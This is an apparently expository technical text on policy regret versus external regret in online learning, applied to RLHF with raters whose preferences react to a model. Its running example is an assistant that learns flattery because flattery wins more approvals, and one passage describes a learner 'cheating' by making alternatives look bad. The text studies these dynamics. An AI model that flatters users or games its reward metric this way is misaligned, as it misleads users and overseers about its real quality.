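In principle, we can use a log to estimate the loss from always playing one action if the learner sometimes happened to repeat that action for the whole length of the environment's memory, but such runs are rare. When a learner chooses at random among $K$ options and the memory is $m$ rounds, Kim and colleagues' bound on the mean square of the resulting estimate is $K^{m+1}$. For ten options and a memory of three rounds, the bound is 10,000, even though the losses never exceed 1.

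Their paper concerns language-model systems that keep choosing among prompts and fine-tuned versions of a model. One example is a coding agent whose edits stay in a shared workspace, so each new configuration inherits the code from earlier ones. They also construct an extreme case with two configurations. The flattering assistant could recover by being candid for a round, but a system that starts with the wrong configuration here enters a bad state it can never leave. It then loses 1 in every later round, whichever configuration it uses. Its external regret is zero, because no alternative would have done better in the bad state. Its policy regret is $T-1$, because the other configuration would have avoided that state and lost nothing.

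Kim and colleagues also split policy regret into two parts. *Selection regret* is the difference between the total for the best constant choice and the learner's total when each of its choices is scored as if the learner had made it all along. The *signed state effect* is the amount that the learner's actual, mixed history added to or subtracted from the learner's total.

For constant flattery, the state effect is zero, so the whole 299.6 is selection regret, which comes from picking the wrong behaviour. An assistant that alternates between flattery and candour gets 0.9 and 0.2 in turn, an average of 0.55, which is 0.25 per round less than constant candour would earn. If each choice were scored as though the assistant had always made it, the average would be about 0.65. So roughly 0.15 of the shortfall comes from selection and 0.10 from mixing the two behaviours.

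The state effect can also be favourable. In Kim and colleagues' controlled experiments, switching less often reduced losses when mixed histories were harmful but increased them when mixed histories were helpful.

### A variation budget that depends on the learner

Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, brought variation budgets to bandit problems. They consider every sequence of average rewards whose total change stays within a budget $V_T$, and ask how a learner would do on the worst of them. Each sequence fixes the average reward of every option in every round, regardless of what the learner does. The budget therefore doesn't depend on the learner, and a developer could in principle estimate it before training.

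With a reacting rater it is no longer that. The same rater, over the same 1,000 rounds, produces three very different amounts of variation:

| Assistant's behaviour | Preference shifts | Total variation | Expected approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always candid | 0 | 0 | 800 |
| Always flattering | 1 | 0.6 | 500.4 |
| Alternating, flattery first | 999 | 599.4 | 550 |

For the alternating assistant, variation grows in proportion to $T$. Besbes and colleagues show that no learner can guarantee sublinear dynamic regret under a budget that grows this fast, so the theorem guarantees nothing here. Variation is also a poor measure of harm in this table. The alternating assistant causes about a thousand times as much variation as the flattering one and still gets more approvals.

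A sensible learner wouldn't alternate forever, but it has to explore. In Saha and Gupta's algorithm, each of the two copies of EXP3 makes a share $\gamma$ of its picks at random, where

$$\gamma = \tfrac12\left(\frac{K V_T}{T}\right)^{1/3}.$$

Suppose there are two options, a million rounds and a variation budget of 10. Even after both copies have settled on one option, the other will turn up by chance in about 13,500 rounds. If seeing it moves a win probability by only 0.01 for one round, and the probability then moves back, exploration alone produces a total variation of about 270, which is 27 times the budget.

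Setting a larger budget in advance doesn't solve this, because the algorithm explores more when the budget is larger. As long as each random pick moves preferences by some fixed amount, exploring produces variation of order $V_T^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. That eventually exceeds $V_T$ for any budget that grows more slowly than $T$. Under these conditions no sublinear budget is consistent with the algorithm's own behaviour. (Raters who ignore an occasional odd answer would escape the argument.)

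Methods that discount old labels have a related weakness. Son and colleagues attribute drift to external factors, and under that assumption an old label describes preferences that people no longer hold. If the learner caused the drift, however, it may be able to bring those preferences back.

Suppose the assistant is candid for 100 rounds and then flatters for 50, except for a candid answer in the fifth round of every ten. In the unweighted record, candour has an expected approval rate of 77% and flattery 55%, which is the right ranking. If every label loses 5% of its weight per round, as in the earlier example, candour drops to 48% while flattery stays at 55%, so the ranking reverses. Forgetting faster is the usual remedy for drift, but here it discards the only good evidence about candour. Keeping every label at full weight isn't a general cure either, since enough candid answers to a flattered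 rater would eventually lower candour's unweighted average too.

### Making the alternatives look bad

Regret is the difference between the learner's loss and a comparator's, so a learner can reduce it by lowering its own loss or by raising the comparator's. Arora and colleagues call the second route cheating. They imagine an algorithm that finds an action after which the adversary always assigns the maximum loss to every action. If the algorithm keeps playing that action, its loss grows as fast as every competitor's, and its external regret levels off at a constant. By that measure this is "the best possible outcome", even though the algorithm has learned nothing about which actions are good.

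The assistant can do the same without anyone designing it to cheat. If it is always candid, its external regret is 100, because flattery in the last slot would have earned 900 approvals instead of 800. If it switches to constant flattery, its external regret falls to zero, but it earns 299.6 fewer approvals.

A developer's product test could go wrong in a similar way. If the test randomly mixes flattering and candid answers within each user's conversations, flattery scores 0.7 and candour 0.5. If it instead gives some users only flattery and others only candour for long enough, candour scores 0.8 and flattery 0.5. The second design estimates the quantities in policy regret, because each group of users has reacted to the behaviour being tested.

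A learner can also have low regret because its set of alternatives is weak, regardless of any reactions to its choices. Kim and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B, a recent open-weight model, answer database questions from the Spider benchmark. A selector that could change only the prompt had lower regret, relative to its own candidates, than one that could change both the prompt and the model's parameters. The prompt-only selector also failed more often, because its candidates didn't include the strongest configurations. Policy regret doesn't prevent this, because it corrects the history on which a learner judges its alternatives, and someone still has to supply good alternatives.

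### Bounds that stay true

The theorems about EXP3 still hold. Arora and colleagues note that its external regret over $T$ rounds with $k$ actions is at most $\sqrt{7Tk\ln k}$ against any adaptive adversary, even one with unlimited memory. Saha and Gupta's proof also seems to hold when raters react to the learner, as the previous section explained, though proofs that rely on random replays may not.

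For two actions and a million rounds, the EXP3 bound is about 3,100, or only 0.003 per round. Every candid answer adds at least 0.1 to the assistant's external regret, because flattery in that round would have earned at least that much more. To keep the total below 3,100, the assistant can give at most about 31,000 candid answers, so it must flatter at least 96% of the time, and more often under a tighter bound. It ends up some 290,000 approvals behind constant candour.

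*Robust Learning with Private Information* (2025) describes the difficulty in screening, an economic setting where one party makes offers partly to find out what the other privately knows. It argues that the comparison behind guarantees of low external regret may be meaningless when the other side adapts, not that the guarantees are too weak. Demanding low external regret in this setting can also distort behaviour, since it forces the learner to run experiments that reveal the other party's type.

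The EXP3 bound limits how much the learner could have gained by acting differently against the reactions it actually met. This is the right measure when each annotator judges only one answer, because no earlier answer can have changed that annotator's taste, and external and policy regret are then equal. When a user talks to the same assistant every day, earlier answers can change the user's taste, so the two kinds of regret can differ.

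### When the two regrets conflict, and when they agree

The flattering assistant cannot keep both external regret and policy regret low. Each candid round adds at least 0.1 to external regret, and each flattering round adds at least 0.3 to policy regret, apart from a one-off reduction of at most 0.4 at the end. Every round is either candid or flattering, so at least one of the two regrets must grow in proportion to $T$.

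Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, prove that such conflicts exist for adversaries with longer memories as well. In the simplest case of their construction, the player chooses 0 or 1 each round and receives a reward:

- If the previous two actions were both 1, repeating 1 earns ½ and switching to 0 earns 1.
- After any other pair of actions, both choices earn nothing.

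The best constant action is 1, which earns ½ per round after the first few rounds. But in each of those rounds, playing 0 would have earned 1, so always playing 1 has external regret of about $T/2$. To keep external regret sublinear, the player must almost never play 1 three times in a row.

Arora, Dinitz and colleagues slightly overstate the effect when they say that this drives the player's total reward down to almost nothing. A player who repeats the cycle 1, 1, 0 has zero external regret and earns an average of ⅓ per round. That is the most a player with zero external regret can earn, but it is still ⅙ per round less than always playing 1 would earn, so policy regret is linear and the theorem holds.

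They then argue that adversaries like this one are artificial, and that real opponents usually pursue their own interests instead of trying to maximise someone's regret. Their positive result is for two players in a repeated game with fixed payoffs. It requires both players to use algorithms with low external regret that are also *stable*: if one player's last $m$ actions had been different, the other's action probabilities would differ by only a small total $S(T)$ over the whole game. EXP3 and its full-information counterpart, multiplicative weights, both qualify, with $S(T)$ of order $m\sqrt{T}$. Then

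$$\text{policy regret} \;\le\; \text{external regret} + \lVert P\rVert\, S(T),$$

where $\lVert P\rVert$ measures the size of the player's payoffs. The proof is short. External regret leaves out the other player's reaction to the comparator, and stability limits how much that reaction can matter.

The flattered rater is far from stable, since a single answer moves its approval of candour by 0.6. A rater who changes slowly seems a better fit, but the theorem measures policy regret against a comparator that replaces only the last $m$ actions and keeps the older ones. This makes no difference when the environment's memory is at most $m$, but a player using multiplicative weights remembers the entire game. Over a million rounds its probabilities move by about 0.001 per round, so ten different actions would barely affect it, while several thousand could reverse its strategy. The theorem's regret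 includes the reaction to ten changed actions but not the reaction to thousands. It would also leave out a gradual shift in a person's taste over a year of daily use. The result is more relevant to an AI judge that trains alongside the learner, but even there it covers only short-term reactions.

In the same paper, Arora, Dinitz and colleagues prove that when both players have low policy regret, their play converges to the set of *policy equilibria*. In a policy equilibrium, neither player could gain by switching to a fixed action once the other had reacted to the switch. Low external regret leads instead to *coarse correlated equilibria*, in which neither player could gain by switching to a fixed action while the other's actions stayed the same. Formally, they describe each player by a function from the other's recent actions to a response, and define a policy equilibrium as a probability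 distribution over pairs of such functions that meets the no-gain condition.

Constant candour passes this test on the assistant's side, because the rater would react to a switch to flattery and approval would fall from 0.8 to 0.5. Candour fails the older test, which assumes the rater doesn't react, because flattery would then raise approval by 0.1. Constant flattery passes the older test but fails the new one.

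That is consistent with another theorem in the same paper, which shows that every coarse correlated equilibrium is also a policy equilibrium, though not the other way round. The theorem guarantees only that *some* pattern of reactions would make the outcome a policy equilibrium. For example, constant flattery would be a policy equilibrium if the rater approved of candour at 0.2 whatever the assistant had done before. The rater in the example reacts differently, but a learner can keep its external regret low without discovering this.

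## When is low policy regret impossible, and when does a limit on memory rescue it?

Policy regret measures what the flattering assistant lost, but a learner can't always keep it low. No algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret against a rater with unlimited memory. If the rater's reactions depend only on the last $m$ actions, a small change to existing algorithms makes that guarantee possible, although they then learn more slowly and the guarantee weakens as $m$ grows.

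### A first impression that never fades

Arora and colleagues prove the impossibility with an adversary that remembers a single fact. For any learner, let $y$ be an action that it chooses in round 1 with probability $p > 0$. Every action has a loss of 0 in that round. If the learner chose $y$ in round 1, every action has a loss of 1 in all later rounds. Otherwise, every action continues to have a loss of 0.

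Nothing the learner does after the first round changes its loss. Its expected total loss is $p(T-1)$, while always playing any one action other than $y$ would have lost nothing. Its policy regret is therefore at least $p(T-1)$, which is linear in $T$. Its external regret is zero because, given the learner's first choice, all actions have the same loss in every round.

The adversary has to know the learner's algorithm to pick $y$, but it doesn't have to predict the learner's random draw. The learner's best defence is to choose its first action uniformly at random. With ten actions, $p$ is then 0.1, and the learner's regret stays at about 0.1 per round however long it continues.

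In preference learning, $y$ might be a breezy tone that permanently puts off one particular rater. The learner can't know this in advance, and it can't find out afterwards, because the rater now marks every answer down and the learner can't go back to test a different opening. Seeing the losses of all ten actions in every round wouldn't help, because all ten would be 1.

A real first impression would rarely do this much damage, but the regret is linear because the damage is permanent, whatever its size. If the wrong opening permanently added only 0.05 to the regret per round, the total would be $0.05\,p\,(T-1)$, which is still linear. If it added the full 1 per round but wore off after 1,000 rounds, the total would never exceed $1{,}000\,p$. The theorem also describes a single environment that never resets. A developer with many users is better placed, since each new user forms a new first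 impression and the model can greet the next person differently.

Arora and colleagues describe a second adversary, aimed at EXP3, the standard bandit algorithm from the earlier sections. This adversary repeats EXP3's calculations and sets each action's loss equal to the probability that EXP3 will choose it in that round. EXP3's expected loss per round is the sum of the squares of its $k$ probabilities, which is at least $1/k$. With ten actions and a million rounds, its expected total loss is at least 100,000.

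If the learner plays one fixed action throughout, the probability that the adversary calculates for that action falls as its losses accumulate, and the loss in each round falls too. With the usual step sizes, the total loss over a million rounds is only in the hundreds. This adversary is a less plausible model of a person than the lasting first impression, but it shows that linear policy regret doesn't require an irreversible mistake. EXP3 never settles on one action, although it could stop losing at any time by doing so. The adversary also needs unlimited memory, because EXP3's probabilities depend on every past loss.

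### Giving raters time to react

An adversary with a memory bound of $m$ can react only to the current action and the $m$ before it. Once the learner has repeated an action for $m$ rounds, the next loss is therefore exactly what it would have been if the learner had played that action from the start. Arora and colleagues turn this into a general method called *mini-batching*, which wraps around an existing bandit algorithm:

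1. Pick a batch length $\tau$ greater than $m$, and divide the $T$ rounds into $J = \lfloor T/\tau \rfloor$ batches.
2. At the start of a batch, let the existing algorithm choose an action.
3. Play that action for all $\tau$ rounds, without giving the algorithm any feedback.
4. Average the $\tau$ losses, give the algorithm this average as if it were the loss of a single round, and let it update once.

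The flattered rater from the previous section, who has $m = 1$, shows why this works. In single rounds, flattery got more approval than candour whatever the previous answer was. In batches of ten, candour averages 0.74 after a flattering batch and 0.80 after a candid one, while flattery averages 0.50 and 0.54 respectively. Candour now correctly ranks higher in both cases, because the previous batch affects the rater's approval of only the first answer in the next.

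The proof compares the learner with a constant action $y$. Let $Z_j$ be the action in batch $j$ and $\hat f_j$ the average loss in that batch. The existing algorithm has some external-regret bound $R(J)$ for a game of $J$ rounds, so

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{J}\hat f_j(Z_1,\dots,Z_j) - \hat f_j(Z_1,\dots,Z_{j-1},y)\right] \le R(J).$$

Since each $\hat f_j$ is an average over $\tau$ rounds, the corresponding gap in total loss is at most $\tau R(J)$. This gap is still external regret, computed with the learner's own history before the last slot. But the last slot is now $\tau$ rounds long, so the rater has time to react to $y$.

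- In the first $m$ rounds of a batch, the rater may still be reacting to the previous action. The loss of $y$ there can differ by up to 1 per round from its loss under constant play. With at most $T/\tau$ batches, this adds at most $Tm/\tau$.
- In the remaining $\tau - m$ rounds of the batch, the rater's whole memory is filled with $y$, so the two losses are equal.
- Fewer than $\tau$ rounds may be left over after the last batch, and they add at most $\tau$.

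Altogether,

$$\text{policy regret} \;\le\; \tau R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right) + \frac{Tm}{\tau} + \tau.$$

Longer batches reduce the second term, because raters spend less time adjusting, but they increase the first, because the algorithm gets fewer updates. For EXP3 with $k$ actions, $R(J) = \sqrt{7Jk\ln k}$, so the first term is $\sqrt{7k\ln k \cdot T\tau}$. If $\tau$ grows like $T^{1/3}$, the first two terms grow like $T^{2/3}$, and the sum is sublinear.

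The same balancing converts other algorithms' external regret of order $T^q$ into policy regret of order $T^{1/(2-q)}$. For bandit convex optimisation, where the learner picks a point in a continuous space instead of one of $k$ options, Arora and colleagues convert a rate of $T^{3/4}$ into $T^{4/5}$.

### Ten actions and a million rounds

Arora and colleagues' basic version sets $\tau = (7k\ln k)^{-1/3}T^{1/3}$, which doesn't require knowing $m$. The leading term of the bound is then

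$$(m+1)(7k\ln k)^{1/3}T^{2/3}.$$

For ten actions and a million rounds, $\tau$ is about 18. With a memory of $m = 10$ rounds, the bound is 0.60 per round. There is no guarantee for memories longer than 18 rounds, because the proof holds only when $\tau > m$.

A learner that knows $m$ can do better. Minimising the sum of the first two terms gives

$$\tau = \left(\frac{4Tm^2}{7k\ln k}\right)^{1/3}, \qquad \text{policy regret} \le 3\left(\frac{7k\ln k}{4}\right)^{1/3} m^{1/3}\,T^{2/3} + \tau,$$

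so the leading term grows with $m^{1/3}$ instead of $m+1$. For the same ten actions and million rounds:

| Memory $m$ | Batch length $\tau$ | Updates | Bound on regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | about 34,000 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 135 | about 7,400 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 628 | about 1,600 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 2,917 | about 340 | 1.03 |

Losses lie between 0 and 1, so no learner can have regret above 1 per round, and the last bound rules nothing out. A bound of 0.48 is also of little use, because the flattering assistant's policy regret was only about 0.3 per round. To bring the bound down to 0.1, the learner needs roughly 1.1 million rounds for every round of memory, or about 110 million when $m = 100$.

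Loose constants explain part of this. If the 7 in EXP3's bound were a 2, every figure in the last column would fall by about a third. The bound for a memory of 1,000 would then be 0.68, which is no longer vacuous but still too weak to be useful.

### Discarding the adjustment period

Knowing $m$ also allows the learner to leave the first $m$ rounds of each batch out of the average:

$$\hat f_j = \frac{1}{\tau-m}\sum_{i=m+1}^{\tau} f_{(j-1)\tau+i}.$$

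Every loss in this average comes from a round in which the learner played the same action as in the previous $m$ rounds. The average therefore depends only on the action in that batch, so the existing algorithm in effect faces an oblivious adversary, even though the rater reacts. For the flattered rater, the averages are exactly 0.8 for candour and 0.5 for flattery.

This widens the choice of algorithms, because many regret proofs cover only oblivious adversaries. Arora and colleagues give the example of bandit linear optimisation, where the loss is a linear function of the action's features. Mini-batching an older algorithm whose guarantee covers adaptive adversaries gives policy regret of order $T^{3/4}$. With discarding, they can use a better algorithm whose guarantee assumes an oblivious adversary, which improves the rate to $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors. The guarantee for ANACONDA,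 the preference-learning algorithm whose proof relies on random replays, also assumes an oblivious adversary.

The learner discards the feedback from the adjustment period, but raters still see the answers given then, so those rounds count toward the regret and the term $Tm/\tau$ stays in the bound.

Coşa and Eliáš (2025), in *Learning-Augmented Algorithms for MTS with Bandit Access to Multiple Predictors*, obtain settled losses differently. Their algorithm usually plays the actions it currently favours, but at random times it holds a randomly chosen action just long enough to observe its settled loss. Its policy regret is of order $(mk\ln k)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, the same growth as mini-batching with $\tau$ tuned to $m$.

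### Stronger comparators

A single constant action is a weak comparator if preferences also drift for outside reasons. Arora and colleagues extend the theorem to comparators with at most $s$ constant stretches, such as formal answers for half a year followed by casual ones. A change of action in the comparator affects only the batch in which it happens, so the last term of the bound rises from $\tau$ to $(s+1)\tau$. The existing algorithm must also have a guarantee against such comparators, as the variant EXP3.S does. The rate remains $T^{2/3}$ for a fixed $s$, but with ten actions, a million rounds and five stretches, the leading term is about 3.3 times as large as for one constant action.

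*Complete Policy Regret Bounds for Tallying Bandits* (2022) shows that a memory bound isn't enough to compete with much richer comparators, even when the learner sees the losses of all actions. In one counterexample, the learner would have to guess a new hidden value in almost every round. A mini-batched learner is therefore guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best fixed behaviour, or the best one with a few changes, but not as well as the best possible sequence of answers. This hardly matters for the flattered rater, since the best sequence earned only 0.1 more approvals than constant candour.

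### Why the rate can't be improved

Arora and colleagues left open whether a better algorithm could beat $T^{2/3}$. They also asked whether mini-batching was necessary, or whether plain EXP3 might have low policy regret. The example of the flattered rater shows that plain EXP3 does not. Its external-regret bound implies that it flatters that rater at least 96% of the time over a million rounds, so its policy regret is linear.

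Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that $T^{2/3}$ is the best possible rate under bandit feedback, even if the adversary's only reaction is a *switching cost*, which adds 1 to the loss whenever the learner changes its action. Their construction has two actions. Apart from the switching cost, the first action's loss follows a random walk, and the second's differs from it by $T^{-1/3}$ in every round. A coin toss before the first round decides whether the second action's loss is always higher or always lower.

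A learner that stays with one action sees only a random walk, which doesn't show which action is better. When it switches, the change in its loss includes the gap between the two actions, but also a random step that is usually much larger. In a million rounds, the gap is 0.01 and a typical step is about 1, so the learner needs on the order of 10,000 switches to detect the gap, and these add about 10,000 to its regret. If it switches much less than that, it can do little better than guess, and it has an even chance of spending most of the game on the worse action, which can also add as much as 10,000. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that the expected regret is at least $T^{2/3}/40$ whatever the learner does.

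For preference learning, the random walk could represent exogenous drift in how generously people rate. If a developer runs one policy in spring and another in autumn, a difference in ratings may reflect only the drift. To separate the effect of the policy from the drift, the developer has to keep switching between the two policies, and raters who dislike change penalize each switch. The problem would be much easier if the losses did not drift and were independent from round to round, because the learner could then try each action for one long stretch and compare the averages, with only $k-1$ switches.

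The proof has a technical weakness because a random walk eventually leaves any fixed interval, while an approval rate must stay between 0 and 1. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) fixes this with a *multi-scale random walk*, in which each round's value is a random step from the value of an earlier round, not always the previous one. The earlier round's number is found by writing the current round's number in binary and changing the last 1 to a 0. Round 12 is 1100 in binary, so its value is that of round 8 (1000) plus a random step, and round 8's value is a single step from the start.

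Over a million rounds, no value is the sum of more than 20 steps, so with small enough steps the walk almost always stays within bounds. Independent noise would stay within bounds too, but it would reveal the gap to a learner that simply averaged. In the multi-scale walk, a single switch still reveals very little. Dekel and colleagues obtain a lower bound of

$$\frac{k^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}}{100\log_2 T}$$

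for losses between 0 and 1. They show that the rate also holds when every loss is exactly 0 or 1, like a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

Seeing more losses doesn't help once the adversary can react in more general ways. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove this for a memory of two rounds by delaying the switching-cost game by one round. Today's loss is the loss of yesterday's action in that game, plus 1 if yesterday's action differed from the one before. Both of today's actions therefore have the same loss, so a learner that sees both losses learns no more than one that sees only the loss of the action it chose. Feng and Loh later obtained the same rate with a memory of one round and bounded losses.

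Ignoring logarithms, policy regret against the best constant action grows at these rates:

| Adversary | All losses visible | Only own loss visible |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | $\sqrt{T}$ | $\sqrt{T}$ |
| Oblivious with switching costs | $\sqrt{T}$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Memory bound of 1 or more | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Unlimited memory | $T$ | $T$ |

The third row matters for developers who hope to solve the problem by having raters score every candidate answer instead of one. All those scores come from a rater with the same history, so they don't show how a rater with a different history would judge the answers.

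These lower bounds show how fast regret must grow, but they leave its size in practice largely open. For ten actions and a million rounds, Dekel and colleagues' formula guarantees a regret of at least about 11, while the upper bound for a memory of one round is about 103,000. A better algorithm or a sharper proof could therefore greatly improve the figures in the earlier table, but neither could change the rate. Halving the regret per round would still take eight times as many rounds, compared with four times under a $\sqrt{T}$ rate. Faster learning requires assumptions about how raters react, such as the smooth reactions under which Arora obtains $\sqrt{T}$.

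### A schedule for RLHF

None of these theorems is about RLHF, so what follows is an inference from them. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual online loop, in which the learner updates the policy after every comparison. If raters react to what they see, their preferences never have time to settle. A mini-batched version would work as follows.

1. The developer prepares a list of $K$ candidate policies, such as versions of a model trained to answer in different styles.
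2. The learner picks one policy and holds it fixed for $\tau$ interactions with each rater.
3. It discards the labels from the first $m$ interactions, while raters are still adjusting.
4. It turns the remaining $\tau - m$ labels into a single score for the policy.
5. It updates the probabilities of the candidate policies once and picks the next one.

For $m = 100$ and a million rounds, the learner would update about 1,600 times instead of a million and discard 16% of the labels.

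The rounds here are interactions *per rater*, because each rater's memory covers only what that rater has seen. A million labels split evenly among a thousand raters give only a thousand rounds each, and with ten policies and $m = 100$ the bound then gives no useful guarantee. Even someone who talks to an assistant 20 times a day for a year provides only 7,300 rounds. With two candidate policies and a memory of ten interactions, the bound for that user is about 0.46 per round.

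A developer can improve on this with the product test described earlier, in which each group of users is exposed to only one policy. If the groups don't influence each other, exogenous drift that affects them all equally also cancels out of the comparison. This removes the main difficulty in the lower-bound proofs. The theorems treat the raters as a single environment, so they don't show how much this would help.

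The schedule also needs a value for $m$, which depends on how long a model's influence on real raters lasts. If the developer assumes 100 interactions and the true figure is 1,000, the labels that remain after discarding still reflect earlier policies. Memory that fades gradually is less of a problem. If the total effect of old answers starts at 1 and halves every ten interactions, it drops below 0.01 after 67, so setting $m$ to 67 should introduce an error of at most 0.01 per round. Arora proves a guarantee for memory that fades geometrically, in a setting where the learner also deploys one policy at a time. That algorithm sets a maximum length for each deployment, rather than a fixed one, and stops early if the data contradict the model of the world and the opponent that it used to choose the policy.

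### What pairwise labels leave unproved

Step 4 is the weakest part of the translation. Mini-batching needs the average loss of the policy that the learner held, which a comparison doesn't provide. If both answers in every pair come from the same policy, as in the usual loop, each side wins half the time on average, however satisfied the raters are.

Fitting a Bradley–Terry model doesn't recover the absolute level of reward, since only differences in reward affect its predictions. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) resolves this ambiguity by measuring rewards relative to a "calibration policy". That is enough to rank responses for a fixed rater, but if a policy lowers all rewards equally, the drop still won't show up in comparisons.

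Another option is to compare the policy's output with that of a fixed reference policy, as *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) does in a more general setting. The win rate against the reference would give each policy one score per batch, but it could be the wrong score, because the policy also changes how raters judge the reference.

Suppose the reference is candid, and raters pick the answer they approve of, or toss a coin if they approve of both or neither. Once raters are used to flattery, they approve of flattering answers 50% of the time and candid ones 20%, so flattery beats the reference in 65% of comparisons. A candid policy wins only 50%, since it is the same as the reference. The schedule would choose flattery, although candour earns 80% approval and flattery 50%. (This also assumes that seeing the reference's answers doesn't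 affect the raters, which is doubtful.)

Even when a win rate is the right goal, pairwise labels probably make learning slower. In *Adversarial Dueling Bandits*, Saha, Koren and Mansour (2020) study raters whose preferences change arbitrarily but do not depend on the learner's choices. They score each option by its *Borda score*, the probability that it beats another option drawn at random. The best possible regret is of order $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ up to logarithmic factors, compared with $\sqrt{T}$ for ordinary bandits. Regret is higher because finding the best option may require comparing it with options the learner already knows are poor.

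Putting $q = 2/3$ into Arora and colleagues' conversion would give policy regret of order $T^{3/4}$. Ignoring constants, that is about 32,000 for a million rounds, compared with 10,000 for $T^{2/3}$. This rate is only a guess. Saha and colleagues assume an oblivious adversary, so the learner would have to know $m$ and discard the first $m$ labels of each batch. It would also have to hold a *pair* of options fixed throughout the batch. Raters would then settle into a reaction to the pair, but the policy regret of a single policy depends on how they react to that policy alone.

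The simplest remedy is to also ask raters for an absolute judgment, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on the one answer they received. The policy's loss is then one minus its approval rate, and the original theorem applies to the $K$ candidate policies as long as the memory bound holds.

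## What must be true of raters' reactions for faster learning to be possible?

The $T^{2/3}$ lower bounds in the previous section combine raters' reactions with exogenous drift. Without the drift, regret can grow as slowly as $\sqrt{T}$, the rate for raters who don't react at all. Ignoring constants, regret over a million rounds is 1,000 at the $\sqrt{T}$ rate and 10,000 at the $T^{2/3}$ rate.

Removing the drift is enough only if the learner chooses from a short list of policies. For larger sets, the theorems also require some regularity in how people react, so that their reaction to one policy is evidence about their reaction to others. Each of these conditions is an assumption about people, and some are much more plausible than others.

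### Reactions that don't change over time

In *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024) work out how regret depends on what the learner may assume about the other player. In a *Markov game*, two players act at each step, and the next state depends on their actions and on chance. In preference learning, a game could be a conversation of $H$ steps, where each of the $S$ states combines a topic with a point in the conversation. The learner chooses among $A$ kinds of reply, and the rater among $B$ responses, such as a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down. A deterministic policy picks one kind of reply for every state at every step.

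The rater reacts to the learner's recent policies. Nguyen-Tang and Arora count the current policy as part of the memory bound $m$, so a rater with $m=1$ reacts only to the policy now in use, and one with $m=0$ doesn't react at all. Up to constants and logarithms, they prove these bounds on policy regret over $T$ conversations:

| Assumption about the rater | Policy regret |
|---|---|
| Unlimited memory | at least $T$ |
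| Bounded memory, reactions may change over time | at least $\sqrt{T(SA/N)^N}$ |
| Bounded memory, stationary reactions | at least $\min(T, A^{HS})$ |
| Stationary and consistent reactions, $m=1$ | at most $H^3S^2AB+\sqrt{H^5SA^2B\,T}$ |
| Stationary and consistent reactions, any known $m$ | at most $(m-1)H^2SAB + C\sqrt{T/d^*}$ |

Here $C$ is a polynomial in $H$, $S$, $A$ and $B$. Learning fails with unlimited memory because a rater's first impression may never fade, as in the previous section.

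The bound that depends on $N$ holds even for raters who ignore the learner. For example, it applies when there are $N$ kinds of user and the learner can't tell which kind it is talking to in each conversation. With ten kinds, 20 states and five replies, the factor $(SA/N)^N$ is ten billion, and the learner needs at least on the order of that many conversations to find a good policy. Regret still grows like $\sqrt{T}$ eventually, but only after more conversations than any developer could wait for.

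Reactions are *stationary* if the same recent policies always lead to the same probability of each response. A stationary rater can still respond randomly, for example by approving of an answer 70% of the time. Stationarity excludes exogenous drift. After a month of using the same version of an assistant, a stationary rater would judge it the same way in October as in March, whatever had happened in the news or in their life in between. The readers who turned to medical stories during the pandemic would fail this condition.

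Stationarity is enough for faster learning when the list of policies is short. If the rater reacts only to the current policy, the learner can treat each policy as one option in an ordinary bandit problem. Nguyen-Tang and Arora note that the learner's policy regret is then at most of order $H\sqrt{T|\Pi|}$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies. With ten policies and a million one-step conversations, that is about 3,200, or 0.003 per conversation.

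### Why a large set of policies is hard

The number of policies grows very quickly. With two kinds of reply, seven states and three steps, there are $2^{21}$ deterministic policies, or about 2.1 million.

To show that this matters, Nguyen-Tang and Arora construct a rater who gives one secret policy a reward of 1 at the end of each conversation. Every other policy earns nothing, even if it differs from the secret one in a single reply. Although the rater is stationary and reacts only to the current policy, the learner finds out from each failure only that the policy it tried was wrong. It therefore has to try the policies one by one, and a million conversations aren't enough to try half of them.

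Having raters explain their reactions doesn't make faster learning possible. Nguyen-Tang and Arora note that the bound still holds when the opponent reveals its whole strategy after each game, because that strategy is still a reaction to the policy just played. Even if a user fully explains how they respond to the current assistant, we may learn nothing about how they would respond to another one.

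Few people react this arbitrarily. If a developer changes only how an assistant answers tax questions, users will probably judge its recipes much as before. Nguyen-Tang and Arora define an exact version of this property. They call reactions *consistent* if, whenever two sequences of policies give the same replies in some state at some step, the rater responds to both in the same way there. With consistent reactions, the learner in the example above has to learn only $HSA = 42$ reactions, one for each combination of step, state and reply, instead of 2.1 million.

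Their algorithm for $m=1$ estimates these reactions from the record and chooses the policy that would do best if every remaining uncertainty turned out in its favour. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the leading term of its bound for the same small example with two possible ratings is about 117,000 over a million conversations, or 0.12 per conversation out of a possible 3.

The algorithm for general $m$ repeats each policy and ignores the first $m-1$ conversations, to give raters with longer memories time to adjust. It gradually discards policies that are clearly worse. Its bound also includes a factor of $\sqrt{1/d^*}$, where $d^*$ is the smallest nonzero probability with which any policy reaches any situation. If that probability is 1 in 10,000, the factor is 100. Nguyen-Tang and Arora suspect that some dependence on $d^*$ is unavoidable but have not proved it.

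Consistency is a strong assumption about people because it rules out trust that carries over between topics. Someone who catches an assistant inventing a recipe may start to doubt its medical advice, even though the medical answers haven't changed. Nguyen-Tang and Arora defend the condition as natural for opponents who pursue their own interests, but a self-interested user who plans ahead can also violate it. For example, such a user may answer the assistant's first question only if they expect it to handle the next step well.

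They do allow small violations. If the log-probability of any response can differ by up to $\zeta$ between two cases that should match, regret increases by at most order $\zeta T$. With $\zeta = 0.01$, the probabilities can differ by about 1% and the extra regret is of order 0.01 per conversation, which more data won't remove.

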